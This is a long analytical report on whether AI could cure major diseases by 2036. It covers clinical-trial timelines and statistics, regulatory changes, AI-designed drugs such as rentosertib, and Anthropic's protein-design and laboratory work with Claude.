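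On the other hand, drug companies would make a lot of money if Amodei is right about trials. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin, so faster trials mean more years of sales without competition. Companies also need the help. 刘 cites research on 20 large drug companies by the consulting firm Deloitte. It found that the average cost of developing a drug rose from $2.23 billion in 2024 to $2.67 billion in 2025. The expected return was 7%, or 2.9% without the new weight-loss and diabetes drugs.

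Drug companies are also spending on AI. Nine of the ten largest are Anthropic's customers, and each paid it at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. That is a tiny sum for companies of this size, so it shows interest more than confidence. Lilly and the chip maker Nvidia have promised up to $1 billion over five years for AI drug discovery and robotics, according to 金融界. Executives would not do this if they thought AI was useless. They may still prefer modest forecasts, because their shareholders will hold them to any date they give.

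Narasimhan's opinion deserves particular weight because he has interests on both sides. As head of Novartis he might want to play down a new competitor, but as a director of Anthropic he has good reason to want people to believe its story. He still rejected the timeline in public, four days after the shares began trading. He also thought the truth probably lay between the AI companies' high hopes and the drug industry's doubts, so he was criticising his own industry as well.

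It is hard to find an independent biologist or drug executive who defends Amodei's date. Enthusiasts tend to have a commercial interest. Scientist.com, which sells drug companies a platform for buying research services, published *The End of Pharma as We Know It*, a blog post predicting that AI agents will "accelerate the end of human disease". Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotech company Dyno Therapeutics, partly supports Amodei's prediction. Without giving a date, he told Transformer that AI would not itself cure cancer but would "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease.

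This agreement among experts is weaker than it looks, since people who found the forecast reasonable had little to gain by saying so while others were mocking it. Specialists can also be too cautious. In early 2020, many said that a COVID-19 vaccine within 18 months would be remarkably fast, but regulators authorised the first ones before the year ended.

The critics' experience matters most on trials, manufacturing and regulation, where Amodei has little, but he knows more than they do about how quickly AI is improving. Narasimhan said his real disagreement with the AI industry is about how long it will take to fill the gaps in knowledge of the body. Neither running a drug company nor building AI models gives people much practice at estimating this.

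## How much of the time needed to test a treatment could AI remove?

A new drug usually takes about eight years to get from its first human test to approval, and AI could plausibly cut that by one or two years. A very effective drug for a fast-moving disease might take about three years, and at least one cancer drug has come close to that. Amodei's argument depends on trials taking about a year, which is realistic only when a treatment's effect shows within weeks or months and regulators ask for little other evidence.

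### The usual route to approval

Researchers first test a treatment in cells and animals. For multiple sclerosis drugs, the median time from the first animal study to the first trial in patients was four years, and approval came nine years after that study, according to *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?* That is shorter than the industry's average time from laboratory to approval, which Leiden puts at 10 to 15 years.

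Most treatments that researchers try in animals never become medicines. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* covers 281 treatments first studied in animals more than ten years earlier. Half had reached some kind of human study, but only 5% had been approved. The approval rate was 1% for diseases of the circulation, including stroke, and none of the 16 treatments for mental disorders had been approved.

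Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, measured how long human testing took for 340 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2015 and 2022. Drugs on the ordinary route spent a median of 7.2 years in human testing before the company applied for approval, compared with 6.0 years for drugs in at least one of the FDA's programmes for speeding up treatments for serious diseases. The FDA's review added about a year in both groups.

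*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analysed almost 11,000 drug development programmes from 2014 to 2023. About 47% of drugs passed Phase 1, 28% passed Phase 2 and 55% passed Phase 3, and regulators approved 92% of those that companies submitted. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase 1 a 6.7% chance of approval, or about one in 15.

| Disease area | First human test to approval, ordinary route | The same, with a faster programme | Drugs entering Phase 1 that win approval |
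|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases | 8.3 years | 7.0 years | 6.7% |
| Cancer | 7.7 years | 6.3 years | 4.7% |
| Heart disease | 7.0 years | 8.2 years | 6.0% |
| Neurology and psychiatry | 8.7 years | 6.0 years | 5.3% in neurology, 8.8% in psychiatry |

The times come from Wong and colleagues, who grouped blood disorders with cancer, and diabetes and high cholesterol with heart disease. The percentages come from Chancellor. The heart drugs in a faster programme seem to have taken longer, but there were only eight, so the difference may be due to chance.

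Clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. That is longer than Wong's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because Wong's covers only drugs that succeeded. Trials were getting slower while drug companies were adopting AI. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) reports that the 2025 median matched the longest time of the past decade.

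### Counting back from November 2036

If human testing takes seven years and review takes one, a drug has to enter its first human trial by about November 2028, two years after Amodei's forecast, to win approval by 10 November 2036. On IQVIA's ten-year figure, the drug would have had to enter human trials by the day Anthropic released the video.

This schedule leaves no time for a second attempt. Most drugs that reach Phase 2 fail there, often years after their first human test, and a replacement started then would miss the deadline. Companies can get around this by testing many drugs at once. If each drug has a 6.7% chance of approval and the outcomes are independent, testing 44 gives a 95% chance that at least one is approved. For cancer drugs, whose chance is 4.7%, it takes 63. AI could easily supply that many candidates, which supports Amodei's prediction. But drugs aimed at the same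 wrong target will fail together, and most approved drugs are not cures.

AI may also help more drugs succeed. Roland reports that at small drug companies, 75% of programmes that used AI passed Phase 1 in the latest three-year period. They did no better than others in Phase 2, and too few had finished Phase 3 to judge. Replacing Chancellor's 47% Phase 1 success rate with 75% raises the overall chance of approval from 6.7% to 10.6%. That would be a big gain for the industry, but the 75% figure comes from a small group of programmes, and Roland found no effect on overall speed.

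### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that as AI designs better drugs, trials might take, "let's say", one year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replied that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her distinction matters, but very good drugs can be tested in smaller trials, which can finish sooner.

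In a survival trial, researchers wait until enough patients have died to tell the drug's effect from luck. With two equal groups, the number of deaths they need is about:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate on the comparison treatment, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With those values the top of the fraction is about 31, so the number of deaths needed depends only on how well the drug works. The trial needs about 630 deaths if the drug cuts the death rate by a fifth (an HR of 0.8), but about 65 if the drug halves it (an HR of 0.5).

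The time needed to reach that number depends on the disease. The next table shows this time for two imaginary diseases, assuming every patient joins the trial on the same day.

| Deaths without the drug | Effect of the drug | Deaths needed | Patients in the trial | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of patients within a year | Cuts death rate by a fifth | 630 | 1,000 | 19 months |
| Half of patients within a year | Halves death rate | 65 | 200 | 9 months |
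| 2% of patients a year | Cuts death rate by a fifth | 630 | 10,000 | 3.6 years |
| 2% of patients a year | Halves death rate | 65 | 2,000 | 2.2 years |

Amodei is partly right about the speed of testing. In the fast-moving disease, a trial of the more effective drug takes half as long and needs a fifth as many patients. But in the slow-moving disease, a trial of even a drug that halves the death rate needs 2,000 patients and takes more than two years.

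A company could shorten the wait by recruiting more people. With 10,000 patients, the 65 deaths in the slow disease would occur in about five months. But finding 10,000 patients also takes time, and the formula assumes that the drug starts working on the first day. If a treatment prevents damage that would have killed people ten years later, a five-month trial will not detect the benefit.

### What takes just as long with a better drug

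Teslo's example of a slow outcome is broken bones in people with osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model of it, a rat without ovaries, and 84% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for people to break bones. Good predictions of what would work did not shorten the trials, and the cost drove companies away, leaving only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage trials.

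Testing **safety** also takes people and time. If 100 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because dividing three by the number of patients gives the highest risk that is still plausible. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 patients. For drugs that people will take for years for conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines call for about 1,500 patients in total, at least 100 of them treated for a full year. Recruitment and review take additional time, so such a drug cannot get from its first human test to approval in a year unless regulators change those guidelines.

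**Recruitment** depends on finding people who have the disease, live near a hospital running the trial and agree to take part. Companies recruited cancer patients slightly faster in 2025, but recruitment still took much longer than in other fields, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). A drug with very good early results would probably attract volunteers quickly, though they might refuse to risk getting the placebo.

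**Manufacturing** can delay even a drug that works. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports that the antibiotic oritavancin took 223 months, more than 18 years, to get from its first trial to European authorisation. One likely reason is that its makers had to change the production process several times. AI could help manufacturers find a workable process sooner, but they would still have to build the equipment and show that every batch comes out the same.

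### Paperwork and the gaps between trials

AI could probably save the most time between trials, when companies analyse results, choose doses, raise money, plan the next trial and talk to regulators. These gaps fell from a pandemic peak of 32 months in 2022 to 17 months, according to GuruFocus' *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*. They then grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026*. That suggests they now last about 20 months. Much of the work is reading, writing and making decisions, and powerful AI should be very good at this. If it cut the gaps to five months, each drug would reach patients more than a year sooner.

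AI can also search medical records for patients who qualify for a trial, suggest which hospitals to use and draft documents for regulators. Teslo thinks these tools already help "at the margins" but won't shorten trials much without regulatory reform. *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes two reviews from the summer of 2026 that are consistent with this view. One proposed ways to use AI in recruitment and trial design but did not show that AI had cut costs across the industry. The other found the evidence for AI's clinically relevant impact "so far, disappointingly limited".

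That is fair evidence about the AI that companies had been using, but weaker evidence about powerful AI. Even if AI finds eligible patients in minutes, the trial can't start treating them until they agree to take part. But AI that could plan a whole Phase 3 trial overnight would remove a real delay.

### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

Researchers save the most time when they don't have to wait for the outcome itself. Under the FDA's accelerated approval programme, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, but then has to confirm the benefit in further trials. Wong and colleagues found that drugs approved this way spent a median of 4.9 years in human testing, compared with 7.2 years for drugs in no special programme.

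The programme may not have saved all of those 2.3 years, since the drugs that qualify may be better or easier to test. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found that, among drugs for rare diseases approved from 2020 to 2023, 19 that combined accelerated approval with other fast programmes took a median of 7.2 years, the same as similar drugs without accelerated approval.

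The fastest drug mentioned there was adagrasib, for a type of lung cancer, which took 2.9 years from its first trial to the application for approval. It received accelerated approval because it shrank tumours in 43% of patients, though the effect typically lasted less than nine months. So drugs can already get through human testing in about three years, but early tumour shrinkage is weak evidence that a patient is cured.

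Surrogates can also be badly wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. But when researchers ran a large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

AI could help find better surrogates, but Teslo thinks institutions are a bigger obstacle than the analysis. Getting bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis took 12 years, largely because the data were scattered among companies, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the approval process was long and opaque. AI would help analyse the data, but it can't make rival companies share them.

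Finding a good surrogate for a neglected disease could bring in research money as well as save time. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. Regulators accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours.

### Adaptive trials

In an adaptive trial, researchers change the design as results come in, under rules they fixed beforehand. They might drop a dose that isn't working or stop early if the drug clearly works. In a platform trial, several drugs also share one placebo group, and new drugs can join as others leave.

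*Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses data from a platform trial in ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. The paper allows 37 months for a combined Phase 2 and 3 trial, compared with a typical 6.7 years when the phases run in sequence. That would save about three and a half years, more than AI has yet saved in trials. Combining the phases without building a platform can save a similar amount of time.

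This design may not work as well for every disease. Each drug in the ALS trial needed only about 160 patients and six months of follow-up because ALS gets worse quickly. The first four drugs all missed their main goal. The design helped researchers find this out sooner, but it couldn't make the drugs work. AI might contribute most by supplying enough good candidates to keep such platform trials full.

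### Simulated patients

In his June 2026 essay on AI policy, Amodei asked regulators to start deciding what proof they would need before letting AI simulations replace some experiments. The uses he listed included predicting whether a drug is toxic, choosing the dose and replacing some of the patients in a trial's comparison group.

Researchers have two main ways to do the last of these. They can build a comparison group from earlier patients' records, called a synthetic control arm, or they can build a digital twin, a computer model of a patient that predicts how they would have done without the drug. In the 200-patient trial above, either method could in principle replace the 100 patients in the comparison group, which would roughly halve recruitment but not shorten the wait for results from the other 100.

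Past patients may also differ from those in the trial in ways nobody recorded, such as being frailer. Randomly assigning patients to groups guards against this, which is why Nordqvist warns that simulated outcomes can't automatically replace a randomised trial. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that developers should test such models against what happened to real patients, "not merely against other models".

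That requirement is sensible, but it means simulations will come into use slowly. A model trained on existing drugs has little relevant data when a drug works in an entirely new way, and those are the drugs Amodei is counting on. Developers can check a prediction about dosing within weeks by measuring drug levels in volunteers' blood, but they would have to wait ten years to check a prediction about who will have dementia in ten years.

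### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

American regulators did several things Amodei wanted, some before he asked. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on how companies can use AI to support an application. A year later, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency agreed on ten principles for using AI in drug development. According to Nordqvist, companies following these principles should define what each model is for and check it more strictly when more depends on it. The principles give companies a clearer idea of what to prepare, but don't commit either agency to accepting simulated patients.

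In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to phase out required animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs and use computer models and human cells instead. This could save months before the first human trial. In June 2025, it created a priority voucher for drugs that meet national health needs, which it aims to review in one to two months. Standard reviews take about ten months or more, so a voucher could save most of a year.

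In February 2026, the FDA's leaders said that one convincing large trial, backed by other evidence, would normally be enough for approval. The agency had traditionally wanted two. Dropping the second trial could save a lot of money and require far fewer patients, but it could save less time than one might expect because companies often run the two trials at the same time.

Together, these changes might save a company a year or more, but they would barely shorten the longest part, which is following patients. Teslo would like the FDA to copy Australia, where ethics committees approve most early trials and companies only have to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told her that Australian hospitals can start giving patients a drug in about half the time it takes American ones. Faster early trials would especially help AI, because they produce the data that AI systems need to make better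 predictions.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

Amodei's best example of fast testing is the Covid-19 vaccines. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Janssen vaccines each took about eight months to get from their first human trial to European authorisation. The median for infectious-disease medicines was 7.3 years, according to *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*.

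Several things made this possible, and almost none of them depended on AI:

- Scientists already knew which part of the virus to target, from years of work on related coronaviruses.
- Companies overlapped the trial phases instead of waiting for one to finish before planning the next.
- Governments paid for or promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could build up manufacturing early.
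- Tens of thousands of people volunteered within months.
- Regulators read the data as they came in.

Because the virus was spreading fast, Pfizer's main trial, with about 43,000 volunteers, recorded 170 cases of Covid-19 in under four months. Of these, 162 were in people who received the placebo and eight in people who received the vaccine. With an effect that large, even a few dozen cases would have been convincing.

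Safety requirements then determined how long the trial took. The FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers to have been followed for two months after their second dose, which came three weeks after the first. That takes almost three months, not counting recruitment, so the two months that Amodei thought possible would have required regulators to accept less safety data. Taking that risk might have been right in a pandemic that was killing thousands of people a day, but regulators would still have had to decide whether to take it, however smart the researchers were. Even the full trial was too small to reveal the rare heart inflammation that the vaccine causes, mostly in young men. Doctors found it only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

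The Covid vaccines show that companies and governments can remove years of delay when they care enough and spend enough. They could do much of the same for a promising cancer drug, at great expense. But in a trial for Alzheimer's or heart disease, too few healthy volunteers would fall ill within four months to show whether the treatment worked.

### A best case and a typical case

Both timetables below assume that research begins on 10 November 2026 and that the first drug succeeds.

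In the best case, AI cuts the laboratory and animal work on a drug for a deadly cancer from four years to one, human testing takes 2.9 years, as it did for adagrasib, and the company gets a priority voucher. In the typical case, the drug is for a slower disease with no accepted surrogate endpoint. AI halves the early work, as Narasimhan thinks it might, but human testing takes the 7.2 years that Wong and colleagues found for the ordinary route.

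| Step | Best case | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 1 year, to November 2027 | 2 years, to November 2028 |
| Human testing | 2.9 years, to October 2030 | 7.2 years, to January 2036 |
| Review | 2 months, to December 2030 | 1 year, to January 2037 |
| Time left before the deadline | Almost 6 years | None |

If AI also cut the gaps between trials by a year and a half, the typical drug would be approved in mid-2035, leaving about 16 months to make it and get it to everyone who needs it. But if the research had to wait for powerful AI, and that arrived in mid-2028, approval would slip to early 2037 even with the shorter gaps.

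The deadline is much easier to meet in the best case. If work on the cancer drug started in mid-2028, the drug would win approval in about August 2032, and starting in 2026 would leave time for a second attempt. But approval would be based on tumours shrinking, and doctors usually wait five years to see whether the cancer returns. They would therefore find out between 2032 and 2035 whether the people who joined the trials between 2027 and 2030 were cured.

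## What have AI-designed drugs achieved so far?

By December 2026, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had clearly designed. The closest was rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, which entered its last stage of trials in September and could win approval in 2029 or 2030. AI has made several laboratory steps much faster, but nobody has yet shown that it shortens human trials or makes drugs more likely to work in patients.

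### What counts as an AI drug

News reports use the phrase "AI drug" for four quite different kinds of help:

- **Finding a target.** AI searches genetic and medical data for a promising target, or matches an existing drug to a new disease.
- **Designing the molecule.** AI proposes the drug itself, atom by atom or from a set of building blocks. Only these drugs are AI-designed.
- **Running laboratory work.** AI plans experiments, controls equipment and analyses the results.
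- **Speeding up paperwork.** AI drafts trial reports and applications to regulators.

AI's clearest success in patients came from matching an old drug to a new disease. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI used AI to search existing drugs for a Covid-19 treatment and picked an arthritis pill called baricitinib. Large trials showed that it reduced deaths, and American regulators approved it for hospital patients with Covid-19 in May 2022. Approval took just over two years because chemists had designed the pill long before, without AI, and doctors already knew its side effects. Finding new uses for old drugs may be AI's quickest way to help with the four diseases by 2036, but it works only if a drug that can cure them already exists.

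### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs for no known reason. It usually kills people within a few years of diagnosis, and existing drugs only slow it. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, used AI both to choose a target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate molecules that block it. The company went from searching for a target to choosing a molecule in about 18 months. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes the resulting pill as potentially the first of its kind.

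Insilico's Phase 2 trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, had 71 patients in China. For 12 weeks, each patient took either a placebo or the drug, at a dose of 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day or 60 milligrams once a day. Researchers measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a full breath. Patients on 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres, while those on the placebo lost an average of 20. That is encouraging, because people with this disease typically lose around 200 millilitres a year without treatment.

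But only 18 patients took the most successful dose. Their true average change was plausibly anywhere from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186, and the placebo group's from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76. These ranges overlap, so chance may explain part of the difference. Insilico had also designed the trial mainly to test safety, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts years.

The Phase 3 trial should settle whether rentosertib slows the loss of lung capacity in people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. It will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres over 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken the drug, and called this the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval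 to take three to four years if things go well.

AI made the early research on rentosertib quick, but the trials have gone at the usual pace. The first volunteer took the drug in November 2021. If it is approved between September 2029 and September 2030, testing and review will have taken about eight to nine years, which is roughly normal for a drug.

The trial will show whether rentosertib slows lung scarring, not whether it cures it, and lung scarring is not one of Amodei's four diseases. But a good result would be strong evidence that AI can pick a new target and design a drug that works on it in people, which most of the cures he predicts would require.

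### Other drugs in human trials

Few AI drugs had reached human trials by July 2026, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). These are some of the best-known ones besides rentosertib. Two of them came largely from physics simulations, so whether they are AI drugs is debatable.

| Drug | Disease | What AI or simulation did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
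| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | AI helped design the molecule | Dropped after Phase 1 |
| Ulotaront | Schizophrenia | AI picked it out from its effects on mice | Failed two Phase 3 trials |
| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | AI found the target | Failed in an early trial |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | AI found a new use for a known molecule | Dropped after Phase 2 |
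| RLY-2608 | Breast cancer | Simulation guided the design | In Phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis, a skin disease | Simulation and AI guided the design | Succeeded in two Phase 3 trials |

Both drugs for **mental illness** failed. The British company Exscientia said it had found DSP-1181 in less than 12 months, compared with the usual four and a half years. The drug entered human trials in January 2020, drawing headlines about the first AI-designed drug, but its makers dropped it after Phase 1 because it did not meet their criteria.

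Ulotaront got much further. Its developers used a system that films mice and applies machine learning to compare their behaviour on a new compound with their behaviour on known psychiatric drugs. About 900 people with schizophrenia took part in the two Phase 3 trials. The results came out in 2023, and in both trials patients on the placebo improved so much that the drug did no better. Psychiatrists measure schizophrenia by interviewing patients, and even with a better molecule, a large placebo effect can hide a real benefit.

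The **cancer** drug furthest along in the table, RLY-2608, treats advanced breast cancers with a particular mutation. In an early trial, the cancer typically took about ten months to start growing again. That delay is worthwhile for people with advanced cancer, but the drug does not cure them.

Zasocitinib is further ahead than rentosertib. In December 2025 its owner, the Japanese drug company Takeda, announced that the drug had beaten a placebo in both trials and that the company would apply for approval. But its designers relied heavily on physics calculations of how tightly each candidate would bind, a method older than generative AI. If zasocitinib counts as AI-designed, it is the leader. It treats a skin disease, and none of the drugs in the table treats heart disease or Alzheimer's.

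### Isomorphic Labs

Investors have put far more money into Isomorphic Labs than these results might suggest. Demis Hassabis founded the company within Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. On 17 November 2026, a week after Anthropic's video, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion. That brought the total from its three announced rounds to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

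AlphaFold can show where a molecule might fit on a protein. Isomorphic's newer system also estimates how tightly the molecule will bind, so chemists can make and test fewer molecules. The company reports good results from laboratory or animal work in cancer and immune system diseases, but it had not announced a human trial. It had earlier delayed its first trial to the end of 2026, and in its November announcement it still wrote of moving its first drugs "towards clinical trials".

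Isomorphic is more relevant to Amodei's forecast than Insilico because cancer is one of its main fields. If Isomorphic began testing a cancer drug in January 2027 and approval took the usual 7.7 years, the drug would be approved around September 2034, within Amodei's deadline. But about 19 in 20 cancer drugs that enter human trials never win approval.

### Do AI drugs succeed more often?

AI-discovered drugs seem to do better than drugs in general in Phase 1, but there is no good evidence yet that they do better in Phase 2. In the best-known early count, from 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (88%) had passed Phase 1 and four of ten (40%) had passed Phase 2. Chancellor's figures for drugs in general are 47% and 28%.

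In the newest comparison, IQVIA's 2026 figures for small companies, the Phase 1 success rate had fallen to 75% and the Phase 2 advantage had disappeared. Bilodeau also warns that the early lead may not last.

The early Phase 2 figure was never strong evidence. With only ten drugs, four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The comparisons have other weaknesses too:

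- Researchers disagree about which drugs count as AI drugs, and companies have a commercial reason to use the label.
- "Success" usually means that the company moved on to the next phase, which depends on its money and plans as well as on the drug.
- Some AI drugs aim at targets that other companies have already shown to be useful, so they start with an advantage.

A plausible explanation for the pattern is that designers can make a molecule easier to tolerate, and so more likely to pass Phase 1, by choosing one that dissolves well and doesn't act on proteins other than its target. Success in Phase 2 depends more on understanding the disease, which fits Leiden's experience with wrong targets at Vertex.

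Drugs that reached Phase 2 by 2026 generally came from AI systems several years older and much weaker than the models of late 2026, so their results provide little evidence about what the newer models can do. Drugs designed by 2026 models will take years to reach Phase 2, so a fair test of those models won't be possible until about 2030.

### Proteins designed by general AI models

General-purpose AI models can now do some of the design work themselves. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein and blocking or activating it, so a common test is to have AI design small new proteins that attach to a chosen target. In most design projects, 10% to 15% of the candidates do.

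Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes having Claude design binders for 15 target proteins. Claude worked in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, chose where on each target the binder should attach, and ran specialist design programs with almost no human help. Two outside laboratories then made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (27%) bound, and Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. When it worked on one target at a time, its best rate was 35%.

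Hit rates in later tests varied widely. Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, had a hit rate of 50%, but only 12 designs were tested, Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*. In October, Anthropic tried a harder problem, designing proteins that bind to scorpion toxins. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) reports that laboratories tested 211 designs and 17 of them bound, or 8%. Nobody has shown that any of the 17 neutralises venom, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026).

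OpenAI announced similar work on 24 November 2026. Its GPT-6 models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and specialist models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. At least one design bound to each of the five targets, and UA.News put the overall success rate at about 11%. This rate can't be fairly compared with Claude's, because the two companies used different targets and gave their models different kinds of help. Claude's own results ranged from 8% to 50%, depending heavily on the task.

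Several of Claude's 15 targets are relevant to the diseases Amodei named. Doctors have for years had approved cancer drugs that bind to three of these proteins, EGFR, PD-L1 and VEGF-A, but most advanced cancers still come back. Another target, TREM2, affects the risk of Alzheimer's. In 2024 the company Alector reported that an antibody that activates TREM2 had failed to slow early Alzheimer's in a trial of 381 people. For these targets, the obstacle was something other than designing a good binder. Anthropic similarly calls a strong binder "just the first step" towards a drug.

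Anthropic's caution also slows this work a little. In August the company was still blocking the use of its most capable model for life-science research, since people could use the same skills to develop biological weapons. It was planning a programme to give approved scientists access.

### Anthropic's drug programmes and laboratory

Anthropic began its own drug research in June 2026. It chose diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable and said it would do the work needed before human trials, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. The company thought this would fit its public mission and teach it to build better tools for the rest of the industry. In July, Anthropic (2026) also offered researchers on rare genetic diseases up to $50,000 each in Claude credits.

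This choice of diseases is good for neglected patients, but it does little to support the forecast. Cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's are among the most profitable fields in medicine, so they are almost the opposite of what Anthropic set out to work on. Amodei is mostly relying on other companies to find cures for those three, perhaps with Claude's help.

Anthropic announced the programmes at the launch of Claude Science, an app that connects Claude to more than 60 databases and research tools. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes the work of one early user, Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco. His analysis of how inherited genes affect the risk of glioma took about a tenth of the usual time, and his group checked the results independently. This is the company's most direct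 contribution to one of the four diseases, and although it is far from a treatment, it may help to explain who gets brain tumours.

By September, Anthropic also had a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, confirmed this in a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). He said laboratory work is still "the final test" and "will be for a while". The company wants Claude to direct robots there, and in August it released a standard that lets AI models operate laboratory equipment and spot and fix errors. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery.

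Anthropic has also bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up that will help it build drug-development tools. Media reports put the price at about $400 million in shares. It later bought Mithril Medicine, the one-person company with a possible treatment for muscular dystrophy. In a job advertisement, Anthropic described its goal as speeding up the life sciences "by an order of magnitude", the same tenfold figure as in Amodei's essay. But it had not tested any treatment in people, and it told Reuters that it was not competing with drug companies. Deutscher thinks it may license its discoveries to them instead.

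### The vault particle

Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) describes the best-documented example of Claude helping in the laboratory. It came out on 4 November, six days before the video. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped particles, and a typical human cell has about 10,000 of them. Scientists discovered them in 1986 and still don't know what they do. Anthropic's team wanted to know whether simpler organisms could make them too.

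Claude searched about 15 billion proteins for relatives of the one that forms vaults, which are hollow capsules in human cells. Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues tested 44 candidates in bacteria and isolated vaults made from eight of them, as they report in *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules*. They worked out the detailed structure of one made from a viral protein. It has 96 copies of the protein, compared with 78 in a human vault, and about 25% more room inside.

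凤凰网's *Claude协助Anthropic首次解析原核Vault结构，3天纯化流程缩至90分钟* (2026) reports that a method Claude helped to develop purified vaults in 90 minutes, when it usually takes about three days. Claude then processed the microscope data and produced a first complete structure in 34 hours, a job that Anthropic says normally takes weeks. The whole project took less than four months.

Claude also made mistakes. It designed a faulty plan for growing the cells, which delayed the team by two weeks, about as much time as the new method saves on five purifications. It also skipped a standard image-processing step and produced a flawed map. The scientists, who guided the work throughout, caught the flaw.

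The project is impressive as basic research, but it is not directly relevant to any of the four diseases. The team showed that it could make vaults larger, and vaults might one day carry drugs or enzymes into cells, but nobody has tested this use. Basic discoveries often matter later, as Amodei could argue, but 40 years of research on vaults have not yet led to a treatment.

### Which stages have become faster

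AI has produced its largest speed-ups in short tasks. The table gives the figures that companies and researchers have reported.

| Task | Usual time | Time with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a binder, before laboratory tests | Weeks or months | 1–2 days | About 10 times or more |
| Purifying vault particles | 3 days | 90 minutes | 48 times |
| Analysing inherited risk of brain tumours | Not given | A tenth as long | 10 times |
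| Running protein-modelling programs | Not given | A quarter as long | 4 times |
| Checking a compound's identity and purity | 30–60 minutes | About 23 minutes | 1.3–2.6 times |
| Drafting a clinical trial report | More than 10 weeks | 10 minutes | Over 1,000 times |
| Getting from a target search to a first human test | About 4 years | 2.5 years, for rentosertib | 1.6 times |
| Human trials | About 7 years | No measured change | None |

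The modelling figure comes from Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), which describes how Claude rewrote more than 30 programs in under four weeks. The figure for trial reports comes from the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and Anthropic's claim to cut this work "from months to minutes" is probably based on results like this. Neowin's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences aiming to push AI into biotech* also names Novo Nordisk among the companies that reported large savings on clinical documents. The ten minutes covers only producing a draft, which staff still have to check.

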